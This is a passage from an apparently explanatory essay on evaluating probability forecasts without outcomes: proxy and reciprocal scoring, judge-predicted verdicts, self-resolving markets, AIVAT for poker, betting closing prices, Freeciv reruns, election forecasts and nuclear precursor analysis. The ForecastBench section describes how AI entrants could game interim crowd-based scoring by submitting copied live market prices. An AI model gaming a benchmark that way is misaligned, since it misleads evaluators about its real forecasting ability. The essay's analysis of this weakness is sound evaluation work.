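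With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 35% while another says 10%. The second forecast is worse, but it gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 60% of the time. Against a proxy, the first forecaster gets the better score whenever the proxy is above 22.5%, so the crowd forecast used as the proxy only has to be roughly accurate. Over more questions, the luck in the outcomes averages out, but any consistent error in the proxy remains. Witkowski and colleagues infer that their proxy was slightly biased, because its success rate improved more slowly from the fifth question onwards and seemed to be levelling off below the rate for outcomes.

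The proxy was also useful for questions that were still open. When the researchers applied it to the 30 validation questions themselves, it identified the eventual winner 71% of the time, as often as outcomes from 30 other questions did. Someone combining forecasts for 50 simultaneous state elections could therefore use the proxy to decide whose forecasts to weight more heavily before any results came in.

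The forecasters in this study competed to predict outcomes and didn't know about the proxy. If organisers had paid them for matching the crowd, they might have worked less or copied one another, and the crowd's average might have become a worse proxy. The 210 pairs also overlap, and as few as 21 people can form that many, so the result may depend on a small group of unusually active forecasters.

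### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when people know their reward will depend on other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into groups that do not communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The method is meant for questions that outcomes will settle too late or cannot settle at all, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent.

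The paper illustrates the incentives with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie each submit a number, and they win a prize only if all three numbers match. They could each say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same number, none of them gains by changing their answer, whichever number it is, so the prize alone gives them no reason to prefer the careful answer.

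Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by further assuming that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person in the contest does, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the research themselves, and the same argument works for a million forecasters. It depends heavily on the assumption that careful people converge, which gives Bob no reason to worry that Anna's model differs from his. The argument would hold even if the number they converged on were wrong.

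A forecaster may also know something that the other group does not. In the paper's example, she has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language. The article changes her estimate, but she will score better by ignoring it if the other group will miss it. The proposed remedy is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a dozen people, it would be 28%. Even in the larger team, whoever finds the article has to persuade enough colleagues to move the median. The remedy probably works for an overlooked newspaper story, but it is less convincing for a specialist's judgment that her colleagues can't check.

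A related problem arises when everyone starts from the same opinion. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, someone who privately sees heads should say 68% for the next flip. She should expect another private flipper to see heads 68% of the time and say 68%, and to see tails 32% of the time and say 32%. His average answer is then 56%, so if she is scored on the squared difference from his answer, she does best to say 56%. If he reasons the same way about her, both move further towards 50% and end up ignoring their flips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge an earlier result by Waggoner and Chen that rewards for agreement draw out only what forecasters know in common.

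Caring about the truth can weaken this pull towards the shared opinion. If both people give accuracy as much weight as the prize, they stop at about 61%. A large group that pools its information can also weaken the pull. A team that has shared dozens of flips will know which way the coin leans. The woman who saw heads thinks there is an 80% chance that the team will say about 80% and a 20% chance that it will say about 20%, which averages 68%, exactly her own belief. Karger and colleagues' formal model avoids the problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared opinion. In the model, each person's research gives her an independent and unbiased estimate of the truth, which is also her best guess of what the others will say on average. A bigger prize then leads her to research more thoroughly.

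The paper offers practical remedies for other kinds of abuse. Organisers can discourage laziness by having outside judges rate forecasters' written reasons, and discourage collusion by keeping team membership anonymous or adding more teams. They can reduce the advantage of predicting other people's biases by choosing forecasters who have shown little bias in the past. Identifying those forecasters requires checking their earlier forecasts against what happened, so reciprocal scoring still depends on known outcomes.

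### Reciprocal scoring against outcome scoring

In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. They recruited people through Prolific, a survey recruitment website, and analysed the forecasts of 1,284 of them. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including new COVID-19 deaths in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, they gave a median forecast, which they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, and the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

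The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group took part in a $100 lottery in which accuracy did not matter.

The table shows each group's median error. The researchers standardised the errors so that 0 is the controls' average and lower numbers are better. The controls' median is below 0 because a few controls with very large errors raised the average.

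| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error of all five figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored controls | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Outcome scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecast, the study's main measure, the outcome-scored and reciprocally scored groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), but reciprocal scoring beat no scoring (p = 0.001). The two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey, with medians of 41 minutes under outcome scoring and 44 under reciprocal scoring, compared with 37 for the controls.

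The study does not establish that the two methods are equally good. With simple averages instead of medians, the error was −0.18 under outcome scoring and −0.12 under reciprocal scoring. The margin of error on that 0.06 gap is about 0.14, not much smaller than the benefit of outcome scoring over no scoring.

On all five figures together, reciprocal scoring did significantly worse than outcome scoring (p = 0.03). This result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance of each figure from the true value, so someone who honestly gives a wide range does worse than someone who enters five nearly identical numbers. The outcome group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. The outcome group may have done better because they knew more about the events, or only because they gave narrower ranges.

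Participants under reciprocal scoring do not seem to have tried to guess what the panel would forecast. For new COVID-19 cases in India, their typical central forecast was about 122,000, close to the outcome group's 118,000 and the controls' 117,000, while the superforecasters' was about 75,000. The instructions had told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and they apparently followed that advice. Experienced forecasters who know the panel's habits might behave differently.

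The panel also had an independent incentive to be accurate because, according to the paper's main text, the superforecasters competed to predict actual outcomes. The participants, however, read that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching one another. Organisers could not use outcomes to give a panel this incentive on a question about the next century.

### Two teams on pandemic policy

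Karger and colleagues' second study used the kind of questions the method was designed for. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Forecasters earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median.

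The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecasts favoured a mask mandate together with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The forecasters expected these measures together to save more than 40,000 lives in 2020, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost none that year.

Although the teams agreed with each other, they underestimated total deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and the forecasters typically gave a 5% probability to more than 300,000 deaths. The country reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The policy rankings could still be right, since a forecaster can underestimate the pandemic's death toll and correctly estimate which measures would help most. But the teams had read many of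 the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they could easily have shared an error about the policies too.

After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had expected the other team to be biased in a certain direction, and three thought they might have information the other team lacked. So even skilled forecasters working in good faith made some of the adjustments the theory predicts.

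### Predicting one researcher's verdicts

A reference judgment can also come from someone who investigates the question after the forecasters have answered it. The online post *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 experiment of this kind. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking factual claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrial development in western Europe. One was that before the industrial revolution, Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each claim, and forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

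Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and divided six hours of research among them. The forecasters did not know which claims she would draw, so they had a reason to work on all ten. Organisers could use the same method if they had 200 dam surveys and a panel that could rule on only 20. They could collect forecasts on all 200, draw 20 at random and pay ten times as much for each of those. Forecasters would still do best by forecasting honestly, and the average reward per survey would not change, although a forecaster's income would depend more on which surveys were drawn.

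A group of 19 forecasters, recruited mostly from people already interested in forecasting, predicted her verdicts well. Their combined forecast had an average log score of about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for giving 70% to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly what someone gets for giving such an event 5%. A second group, from a website for paid online tasks, also scored about −4, but they were at a disadvantage because nobody had told them who the judge would be.

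The forecasts cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, including the value of everyone's time. According to the companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, each unit of resources spent on the forecasters yielded 72% as much as a unit spent on her. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been much cheaper. Van Nostrand's quick estimates may have been too confident, and averaging several people's distributions would have corrected that by widening the forecast, so the gain may not have come mainly from knowledge of history.

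Before ruling, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments with their probabilities removed. The organisers wanted to help her without telling her what answer to give, and a panel might want to use forecasters' notes in the same way. But the notes that persuaded the forecasters may also have persuaded her, which would have made her verdicts easier to predict. She saw the predictions only after reaching her conclusions, none of which she then changed. When she later spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others, her answers were highly consistent with her earlier ones.

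Consistency doesn't show that her verdicts were correct, and nobody checked them against an independent answer. Forecasters predicted her verdicts poorly in two earlier runs, which had about a tenth of the forecasting effort. The experiment shows that a motivated group can predict the verdicts of a careful researcher whose public methods they can study. It is unclear whether they would do as well with a committee of strangers.

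A reader of the first post made the familiar objection that a forecaster earns nothing for knowing better than the judge. The organisers suggested asking forecasters in future for both their prediction of the judge's answer and their own belief. Someone who predicts the judge well but disagrees with her may know something she has missed. For a panel on dams, a large gap between the two numbers would be a useful warning, provided the organisers gave forecasters some reason to report their own beliefs carefully.

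### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders based on the event's outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that never needs the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the market pays everyone else based on the last trader's forecast instead of the outcome.

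Each of the others earns money for improving on the forecast before hers. If the previous forecast was x, hers is y and the last trader's is r, her payment is proportional to

r ln(y/x) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − x)].

Suppose she raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. If the last trader says 30%, she earns 0.125. If he says 10%, she loses 0.037. Repeating the previous forecast earns 0, so if everyone copies the first number, no one earns anything.

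Because the last trader sees her forecast, she has a reason to mislead him. Under a log score, her penalty is 0.325 if they both forecast 90% and 0.693 if they both forecast 50%, so she would benefit from making him more certain than the evidence warrants. Hiding her forecast from him would remove this incentive but give her a reason to lean towards the opinion they both started with, as in the example of the two coin-flippers.

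Srinivasan and colleagues solve both problems by ensuring that the last trader knows many things that an earlier trader does not. Her influence on him is then very small, and her best guess of his forecast is close to her own belief. The last few traders have too few people after them for this to work, so they get a flat fee. The number of people needed depends on how much each one knows. Suppose every trader privately flips the same coin once, and the question is whether the coin lands heads 80% or 20% of the time. The paper's formula guarantees that her expectation of his forecast is within one percentage point of her belief once he knows the results of 21 flips that she hasn't seen. If the choice is between 60% and 40%, he needs to know the results of 149 such flips.

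The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, share the same starting probabilities and know these things about one another. It also assumes that their pieces of information are independent once the outcome is fixed. This last assumption suits a question with a hidden answer, such as which kind of coin it is, better than it suits the dam. Two engineers who inspect the same seepage will tend to give similar reports whether the dam later fails or stands, so their information is not independent given the outcome. A similar result may hold if the last trader learns enough to know how risky the dam is, but this proof does not cover that case.

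Panel members who have all read the same file don't meet the condition either. The market would work better for producing a ruling from people with different knowledge, such as a geologist, the dam's operator and a local historian. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the few practical tests of related payment schemes have had mixed results. They also warn that probabilities of extreme events may be hard to elicit when outcomes have a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare extremes can be enormous.

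### Open questions on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems partly against other people's forecasts. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, some of its questions come from forecasting sites and betting markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and others are generated automatically from databases of economic figures or armed conflicts. For questions from forecasting sites and markets, according to ForecastBench slides from 2025, it scores a forecast against the crowd's current forecast until the question resolves, and against the outcome afterwards.

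This lets the benchmark rank a new system without waiting for distant events. But the crowd's forecast is public, so an entrant can copy it. Suppose a market puts an event at 30% and the evidence supports 50%. A system that does its own research and forecasts 50% has a squared error of 0.04 while the market stays at 30%, and one that copies the price has an error of 0. After resolution, their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.29, so the system that did its own research is expected to do better. The temporary ranking is therefore wrong in the cases where independent research is most valuable.

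Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises this problem, arguing that it would be surprising if entrants had not discovered that they can submit live market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how its human forecasters compare with AI. ForecastBench's founders gave some systems crowd forecasts from the start. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reports that even with that help, leading models of the time did only about as well as the median forecast from a surveyed group of the public, which is usually better than a typical individual's forecast.

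ForecastBench has since changed how it presents accuracy. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define a Brier Index as 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. When they introduced it, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. Kučinskas et al. say the index is still strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader correctly questioned this. On a single question, the index depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. The index and the Brier score rank any given set of results the same way, but organisers should pay forecasters on the Brier score.

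### Later rulings on rare events

None of these projects asked a panel to rule, years later, on what probability the evidence had supported for a rare event. The crowd in the Good Judgment data, the superforecasters and the two pandemic teams all made their estimates before they could know the result, so hindsight could not affect them. Van Nostrand ruled after the forecasts, but she was judging how credible a historical claim is today. She could use whatever she found and did not have to set aside anything learned since a particular date.

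The results also don't show how well a reference judgment works when probabilities are very small. Study 1 asked about quantities such as temperatures and share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute later used reciprocal scoring in its tournament on existential risks, but the forecasts of extinction can't yet be checked against outcomes. A method that works well on ordinary questions may need new settings for rare events. If a crowd's average for a disaster is 1%, the formula that Witkowski and colleagues used turns it into about 0.01%. If the evidence really supports 1%, a forecaster who says 1% would then get a worse score than one who says 0%.

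## Games, bets and elections where the prior chance can be estimated

In some fields, people can estimate the chance of an event without convening a panel. Poker players can calculate the odds of a card, bookmakers can check their prices against thousands of finished games, and programmers can replay a computer game from a saved position. Metal prices and presidential elections provide far fewer cases, and people still disagree about how to interpret them.

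### Taking the luck out of poker

In 2015 the computer program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand). Poker professionals consider that a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) points out that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

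AIVAT is their method for removing much of the luck from such results. It requires the exact strategy of at least one player, which programmers have for their own program. They also need a rough estimate of how many chips each situation is worth. For every chance event in a hand, AIVAT adds this correction to the result:

average estimate before the event − estimate after it.

Suppose the dealer is equally likely to give the program a strong hand or a weak one. The programmers estimate that the program wins 10 chips on average with strong hands and loses 10 with weak ones, so their average estimate before the deal is 0. If it gets a strong hand and wins 14 chips, the correction is 0 − 10 = −10, which leaves 4 chips. If it gets a weak hand and loses 7, the correction is 0 − (−10) = +10, which leaves 3. The raw results differ by 21 chips and the corrected ones by 1.

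Like earlier methods, AIVAT corrects for the deal in this way, but it also corrects for the program's own random choices. Good players randomise so that opponents cannot infer their cards from how they play. Suppose the program bluffs 30% of the time in some position and otherwise checks (passes without betting). If a bluff is worth an estimated 5 chips and a check 2, the average is 2.9, so AIVAT subtracts 2.1 chips when the program bluffs and adds 0.9 when it checks.

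AIVAT also uses the fact that the opponent cannot see the program's cards, so he would have acted the same way against any other cards if the program had bet identically. AIVAT therefore replaces the chips won in the hand with the average result over all the cards the program might have held, giving more weight to those it was more likely to hold given its bets.

These corrections don't favour either player, because each of them averages zero. In the first example, the correction is −10 half the time and +10 half the time. Poor estimates leave more luck in the result, but they don't bias it. If the programmers had thought that strong hands won 30 chips and weak ones lost 2, their average would have been 14 and the corrections −16 and +16, which also cancel. Only the probabilities have to be right, and they come from the rules of poker and the program's code. Burch and colleagues add that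 a player cannot appear better by adapting her play to the method, much as a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting her beliefs under a proper scoring rule.

In a test on a million hands that a program played against a copy of itself, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the result per hand from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The number of hands needed for a given precision depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten. The improvement was nearly the same against a much stronger program. If Claudico's hands varied as much as these, its losses would reach two standard errors after about 83,000 hands by counting chips, and after about 8,100 with AIVAT. How much luck AIVAT removes depends on how accurate its estimates are. In a miniature form of poker, it cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when the estimates were almost perfect, and by 75% when the opponent played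 at random and the estimates fitted less well.

According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), researchers have used AIVAT or close relatives of it to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus. Needing fewer hands matters most when people have to play them. The match between four professionals and another program, Libratus, lasted 20 days.

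AIVAT's estimates serve a similar purpose to a panel's rulings, but errors in them do less harm. A panel's ruling replaces the outcome, so a panel that underrates every risk can favour the wrong forecaster. AIVAT keeps the outcome and only subtracts the luck from events whose probabilities are known.

Dam owners could use the same method to adjust forecasters' scores for some kinds of luck. Suppose river records show that one decade in ten brings an extreme flood, and engineers estimate that a dam has a 55% chance of failing in such a decade and a 5% chance in any other. A forecast of 10% then has an expected Brier score of 0.45 with a flood, 0.05 without one and 0.09 overall. If the flood comes and the dam fails, the owners can subtract 0.36 (0.45 − 0.09) from the forecaster's score, reducing it from 0.81 to 0.45. They cannot do the same for a hidden fault in the foundation, because nobody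 knows how common such faults are.

### Closing prices in sports betting

A bookmaker's price implies a probability. Odds of 2.00 return £2 for a £1 stake, so a bettor breaks even if half her bets win. Prices move as news and money come in, and the closing price is the last one before the game starts. Serious bettors often compare the price they took with the closing price, because judging skill from wins and losses takes a long time.

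Suppose a bettor takes odds of 2.00 on teams that have a 51% chance of winning. She makes an average of 2p per £1 staked, but it takes about 10,000 bets for her average profit to be two standard errors above zero. Suppose also that the closing prices on her bets, after she removes the bookmaker's margin, imply an average chance of 51%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If she values each bet at its closing price instead of waiting for the result, she needs only about 100 bets to reach the same threshold.

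This works only if closing prices are accurate. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) explains that closing prices are harder to beat than opening prices, and less prone to systematic error, because they include information traders have brought since the market opened. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) compared the average closing odds across bookmakers with results. For bets chosen at random, the odds implied that 38.9% would win, and 38.9% did.

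The same study simulated bets on games where one bookmaker's closing odds were out of line with the average. The average implied that 45.9% of these bets would win, and 44.4% did. The bets still made a 3.5% profit, so a single bookmaker's closing odds can be wrong even when the average is nearly right. The average is therefore the better standard for a bettor to use.

Other evidence is less favourable. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference between opening and closing lines as predictors of American football results, but the line moved by two points or more in only about 10% of games, so a real difference would have been hard to detect. *Beating the House* (2019) describes the evidence on betting market efficiency as "somewhat mixed" and reports consistent profits from betting against casinos whose prices differed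 from the rest of the market. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023), however, retested a strategy for betting on women's tennis that had been profitable until February 2020 and found no further profit over the next three and a half years. Bookmakers may have corrected their prices, or the original profit may have been luck.

A closing price also differs from the probability that was justified when the bettor placed her bet. If she backs a football team on Tuesday and its goalkeeper breaks his wrist on Thursday, the price moves against her even though she read Tuesday's evidence correctly. Over many bets, unforeseeable news should help her about as much as it hurts her. More seriously, a rich bettor can move the price towards her own bet and then appear to have been right. Profits provide a check on this, because someone who has beaten the closing price on thousands of bets and still loses money should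 doubt the closing price.

### Worlds that researchers can rerun

Nobody can check a claim about an alternative past against a result. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that after the Soviet Union collapsed, American conservatives said Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals said the Soviet economy was failing anyway. Both were making claims about what would have happened if Jimmy Carter had won the 1980 election.

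IARPA is an agency that funds research for US intelligence. Its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that analysts who review a failure often conclude that another method would have prevented it. These conclusions become standard practice, although hardly anyone has measured their accuracy. IARPA set up a programme to study such claims. Since nobody can rerun history, it had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

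Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team. 80,000 Hours describes a tournament that used Civilization V, a strategy game in which players build rival empires. Quartz reports that superforecasters also worked on a simulated pandemic. Mellers told Luckbox that they tested counterfactual forecasts by comparing them with simulated games.

In such a test, one empire might have accepted an alliance and survived the game. A forecaster might claim that it would have had a 70% chance of being destroyed if it had refused. The organisers would load the game from just before the decision, make the empire refuse and let the game continue a hundred times. If the empire fell in 40 of those games, the forecast would have a squared error of 0.09. IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. The programme is therefore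 better evidence that counterfactual claims can be scored than that people can make them accurately.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests how well AI systems forecast events in Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Each system reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, how many cities an empire will have at turn 240. For counterfactual questions, the researchers copy the saved game, change an empire's government or give it 500 gold, and continue the game. They currently score each forecast against a single continuation, but propose running each world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happened.

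If the true chance is 10%, the frequency observed in 100 reruns would typically be within about three percentage points of it. The earlier comparison between forecasts of 1% and 10% would then take about two such questions, instead of the 178 dams required when forecasts were judged by whether the event happened.

The frequency across reruns estimates the event's chance, which may differ from the justified probability because the saved game contains everything about the world and the forecaster sees only a report. If the report leaves out a fleet that is about to attack a city, the city might fall in 90% of reruns even though the report supported a probability of only 20%. To estimate the justified probability, the organisers would have to collect many different saved games that fit the same report, rerun them and average the results.

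Lee and colleagues also warn that Freeciv is a simplified world whose computer opponents follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting it may not transfer to the real world, where people adapt. AI systems that did well on their Freeciv questions tended to do well on ForecastBench's questions about real data, but the rank correlation across 30 systems was only 0.43.

### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of raw materials would fall. Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarcer, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 all five were cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Simon won. Many writers have treated his victory as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem.

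In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) examined who would have won Simon and Ehrlich's bet in other periods, and concluded that Simon was lucky. Using American price records from 1900 to 2008, they imagined spending equal amounts on the five metals in each year and checked the inflation-adjusted value ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets (61.6%), with an average return of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of bets lasting 25 years. The decade that began in 1980 was one of the 15 worst for his side.

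Their count is weaker evidence than it looks because the ten-year periods overlap. The bets for 1950 to 1960 and 1951 to 1961, for example, share nine years of prices. The record contains only about eleven separate decades, and a proportion of 61.6% from eleven independent cases would have a standard error of roughly 15 points, so it is compatible with an even chance. Kiel and colleagues report that McClintick and Emmett, in an earlier analysis of only ten separate decades, found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins and would also have won a bet over the whole century.

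Simon's 38.4% share of the 99 bets is also not the probability that the evidence supported in 1980, because 28 of the periods ended after that year. These include the period of the bet itself and the decade to 2008, which was Ehrlich's best. A panel would have to leave these out. It would also have to consider what people knew in 1980 about mines, demand and recent price trends, because a long-run frequency is the same for every starting year.

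*Better lucky than good* (2022) comes closer to what such a panel would do. It treats Simon as an investor who sold Ehrlich's metals short, a trade that profits when prices fall, and judges both men's choices by the information available in 1980. It finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not "with careful portfolio construction". This makes his general position look reasonable, but does not show whether the five metals he picked, in the amounts he picked, had a better than even chance of rising in price.

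Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib. His win is modest evidence about whose estimate was better. If one person had given Simon a 75% chance of winning and another 38%, the result should move a neutral observer from even odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of the first person's estimate. The win is even weaker evidence about scarcity, because recessions, cartels and speculation also affect metal prices, as Kiel and colleagues point out.

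### Competing election forecasts

Presidential forecasters publish probabilities for an event that happens once every four years. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a pundit who picks winners by coin toss. The calculation requires a 95% probability that the forecaster has called more elections correctly than the pundit. It makes the favourable assumptions that the forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent.

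| Elections the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight, a well-known forecasting site, had called three of the previous four elections correctly, which would put it in the row for 75%.

Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. If one candidate in every election truly had an 89% chance of winning, a forecaster who always said 89% would need 28 years to establish a better Brier score than someone who said 50%, but 2,588 years to establish a better score than someone who said 85%. The formula given earlier for comparing forecasts gives numbers of the same order of magnitude.

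State results provide less information than the same number of independent results would, because a polling error in one state often recurs in others. If correct calls in any two of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. had a correlation of 0.3, all 51 results would be worth about three independent ones, according to the formula that Grimmer and colleagues use. They also simulated thousands of years of elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. Distinguishing that model from *The Economist*'s took 84 years using state-level Brier scores and more than 4,000 years using the average error in predicted Electoral College votes.

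The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s model, replied on his blog in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts* (2024). He agrees that results cannot show which of several reasonable forecasts is best, but he objects to the coin-flip comparison because forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner. Nobody who understood the 1984 election would have called it a toss-up. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight made a similar point about states, saying that a random guesser does not know that Wyoming always votes Republican.

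The margin of victory can separate two forecasters better than the result alone. Suppose one forecaster predicts that a candidate will win by 10 points, give or take 4, and another predicts a tie with the same uncertainty. If the candidate wins by 9 points, the win alone favours the first forecaster by about 2 to 1, but the margin favours the first forecaster by about 12 to 1. The gain disappears when the forecasts are close. If one predicts a 1-point win, the other predicts a tie, and the candidate wins by 1 point, the margin favours the first by only about 1.03 to 1.

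Grimmer and colleagues answered that forecasts from 30 or 40 years ago look reasonable in retrospect, but that even a forecaster who is right 85% of the time would need 48 years to stand out from the coin-flipper. This again considers only whether forecasters picked the winner, so it does not answer Gelman's objection. Their stronger argument is that a useful model of vote shares does not justify the exact probabilities it produces. Recent elections have been too close to help much in judging forecasts. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) recalls that in 2024 Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, gave each candidate a 50% chance, a forecast that scores the same whoever wins.

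Some faults in a forecast can be found before the result is known. Gelman thinks the models that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016 may have failed to allow for polling errors other than random sampling error. A panel could have marked down such a model before election day, using earlier studies of how far polls miss. Grimmer and colleagues accept that such arguments can eliminate implausible forecasts, but doubt that they can settle a dispute between serious ones, because each side can call the other's reasoning ad hoc. A panel on the 2024 election might have confidently rejected a forecast of 99% but had little basis for choosing between 50% and 55%.

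Changes in a forecast over time provide another check. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) explains that a sound forecast should be a martingale, meaning that today's probability equals the average of what it may become later. A forecast that stands at 90% should therefore have at most a one-in-nine chance of ever falling to 10%, and a method that regularly produces such swings is flawed. Passing this test does not show that a forecaster is good, because someone who says 50% every day until the election also passes.

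### Testing a panel where the chance is known

AIVAT works because the rules of poker fix the probabilities, and closing prices are credible because people can compare them with the results of thousands of games. A panel ruling on a one-off event has neither advantage. If it assigns a probability of 3% to a kind of event whose justified probability is 8%, no later result will show the mistake.

Organisers could look for such errors by including simulated cases among the real ones they give their panels. They could take a hundred Freeciv games, prepare a report on each at turn 60 and ask for the probability that some city falls by turn 90. Only half the panels would learn what happened, as in the experiment with little-known dams suggested earlier. But here the organisers could also estimate the right answer independently by rerunning many saved games that fit each report, which would let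 them measure the uninformed panels' bias as well as the outcome leakage. Including events with a chance of 1% or less would test the range where the psychological experiments provide least evidence.

A panel's errors about Freeciv games might not match its errors about dams or wars. An engineer may know from experience how often seepage leads to dam failure but have no sense of how often a Freeciv city falls. The test would be most informative about habits a panel brings to any subject, such as never ruling that a probability was below 1%.

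## Institutions that already rule on prior risk

Several institutions already have to judge how likely a harm was beforehand, and a few do so even when no harm occurred. Some give a number and others only a verdict, and they differ in how much the outcome can influence them.

### Near misses at nuclear power plants

Reactor core damage is too rare for regulators to judge power plants by counting accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also studies faults and incidents that could have led to core damage. A review group recommended this in 1978. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

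The evidence comes mainly from event reports that plant operators must file. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that a contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, fully reviews 100 to 200 of these a year and screens out about 85% of them. NRC analysts examine the rest, working in the agency's research office because the commissioners wanted the programme to stay independent of licensing. For each plant, the NRC has a computer model of the combinations of failures that could damage the core, with a probability for each failure. The analyst changes the model to fit the event and reruns it.

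If equipment was broken but nothing set off an emergency, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a backup generator was out of order for a month. If the model gives a probability of core damage that month of 5 in a million without the generator and 1 in a million with it, the increase is 4 in a million. In a 2024 case at the FitzPatrick plant, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency generator. NRC staff listed the fault as lasting 195 days and rated it "White", which means an increase of between 1 and 10 in a million.

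If an event such as the loss of grid power did set off an emergency, the analyst sets that event's probability to 1 and calculates how likely core damage was to follow. When a reactor shuts down while other equipment is broken, the analyst does both calculations and keeps the higher result.

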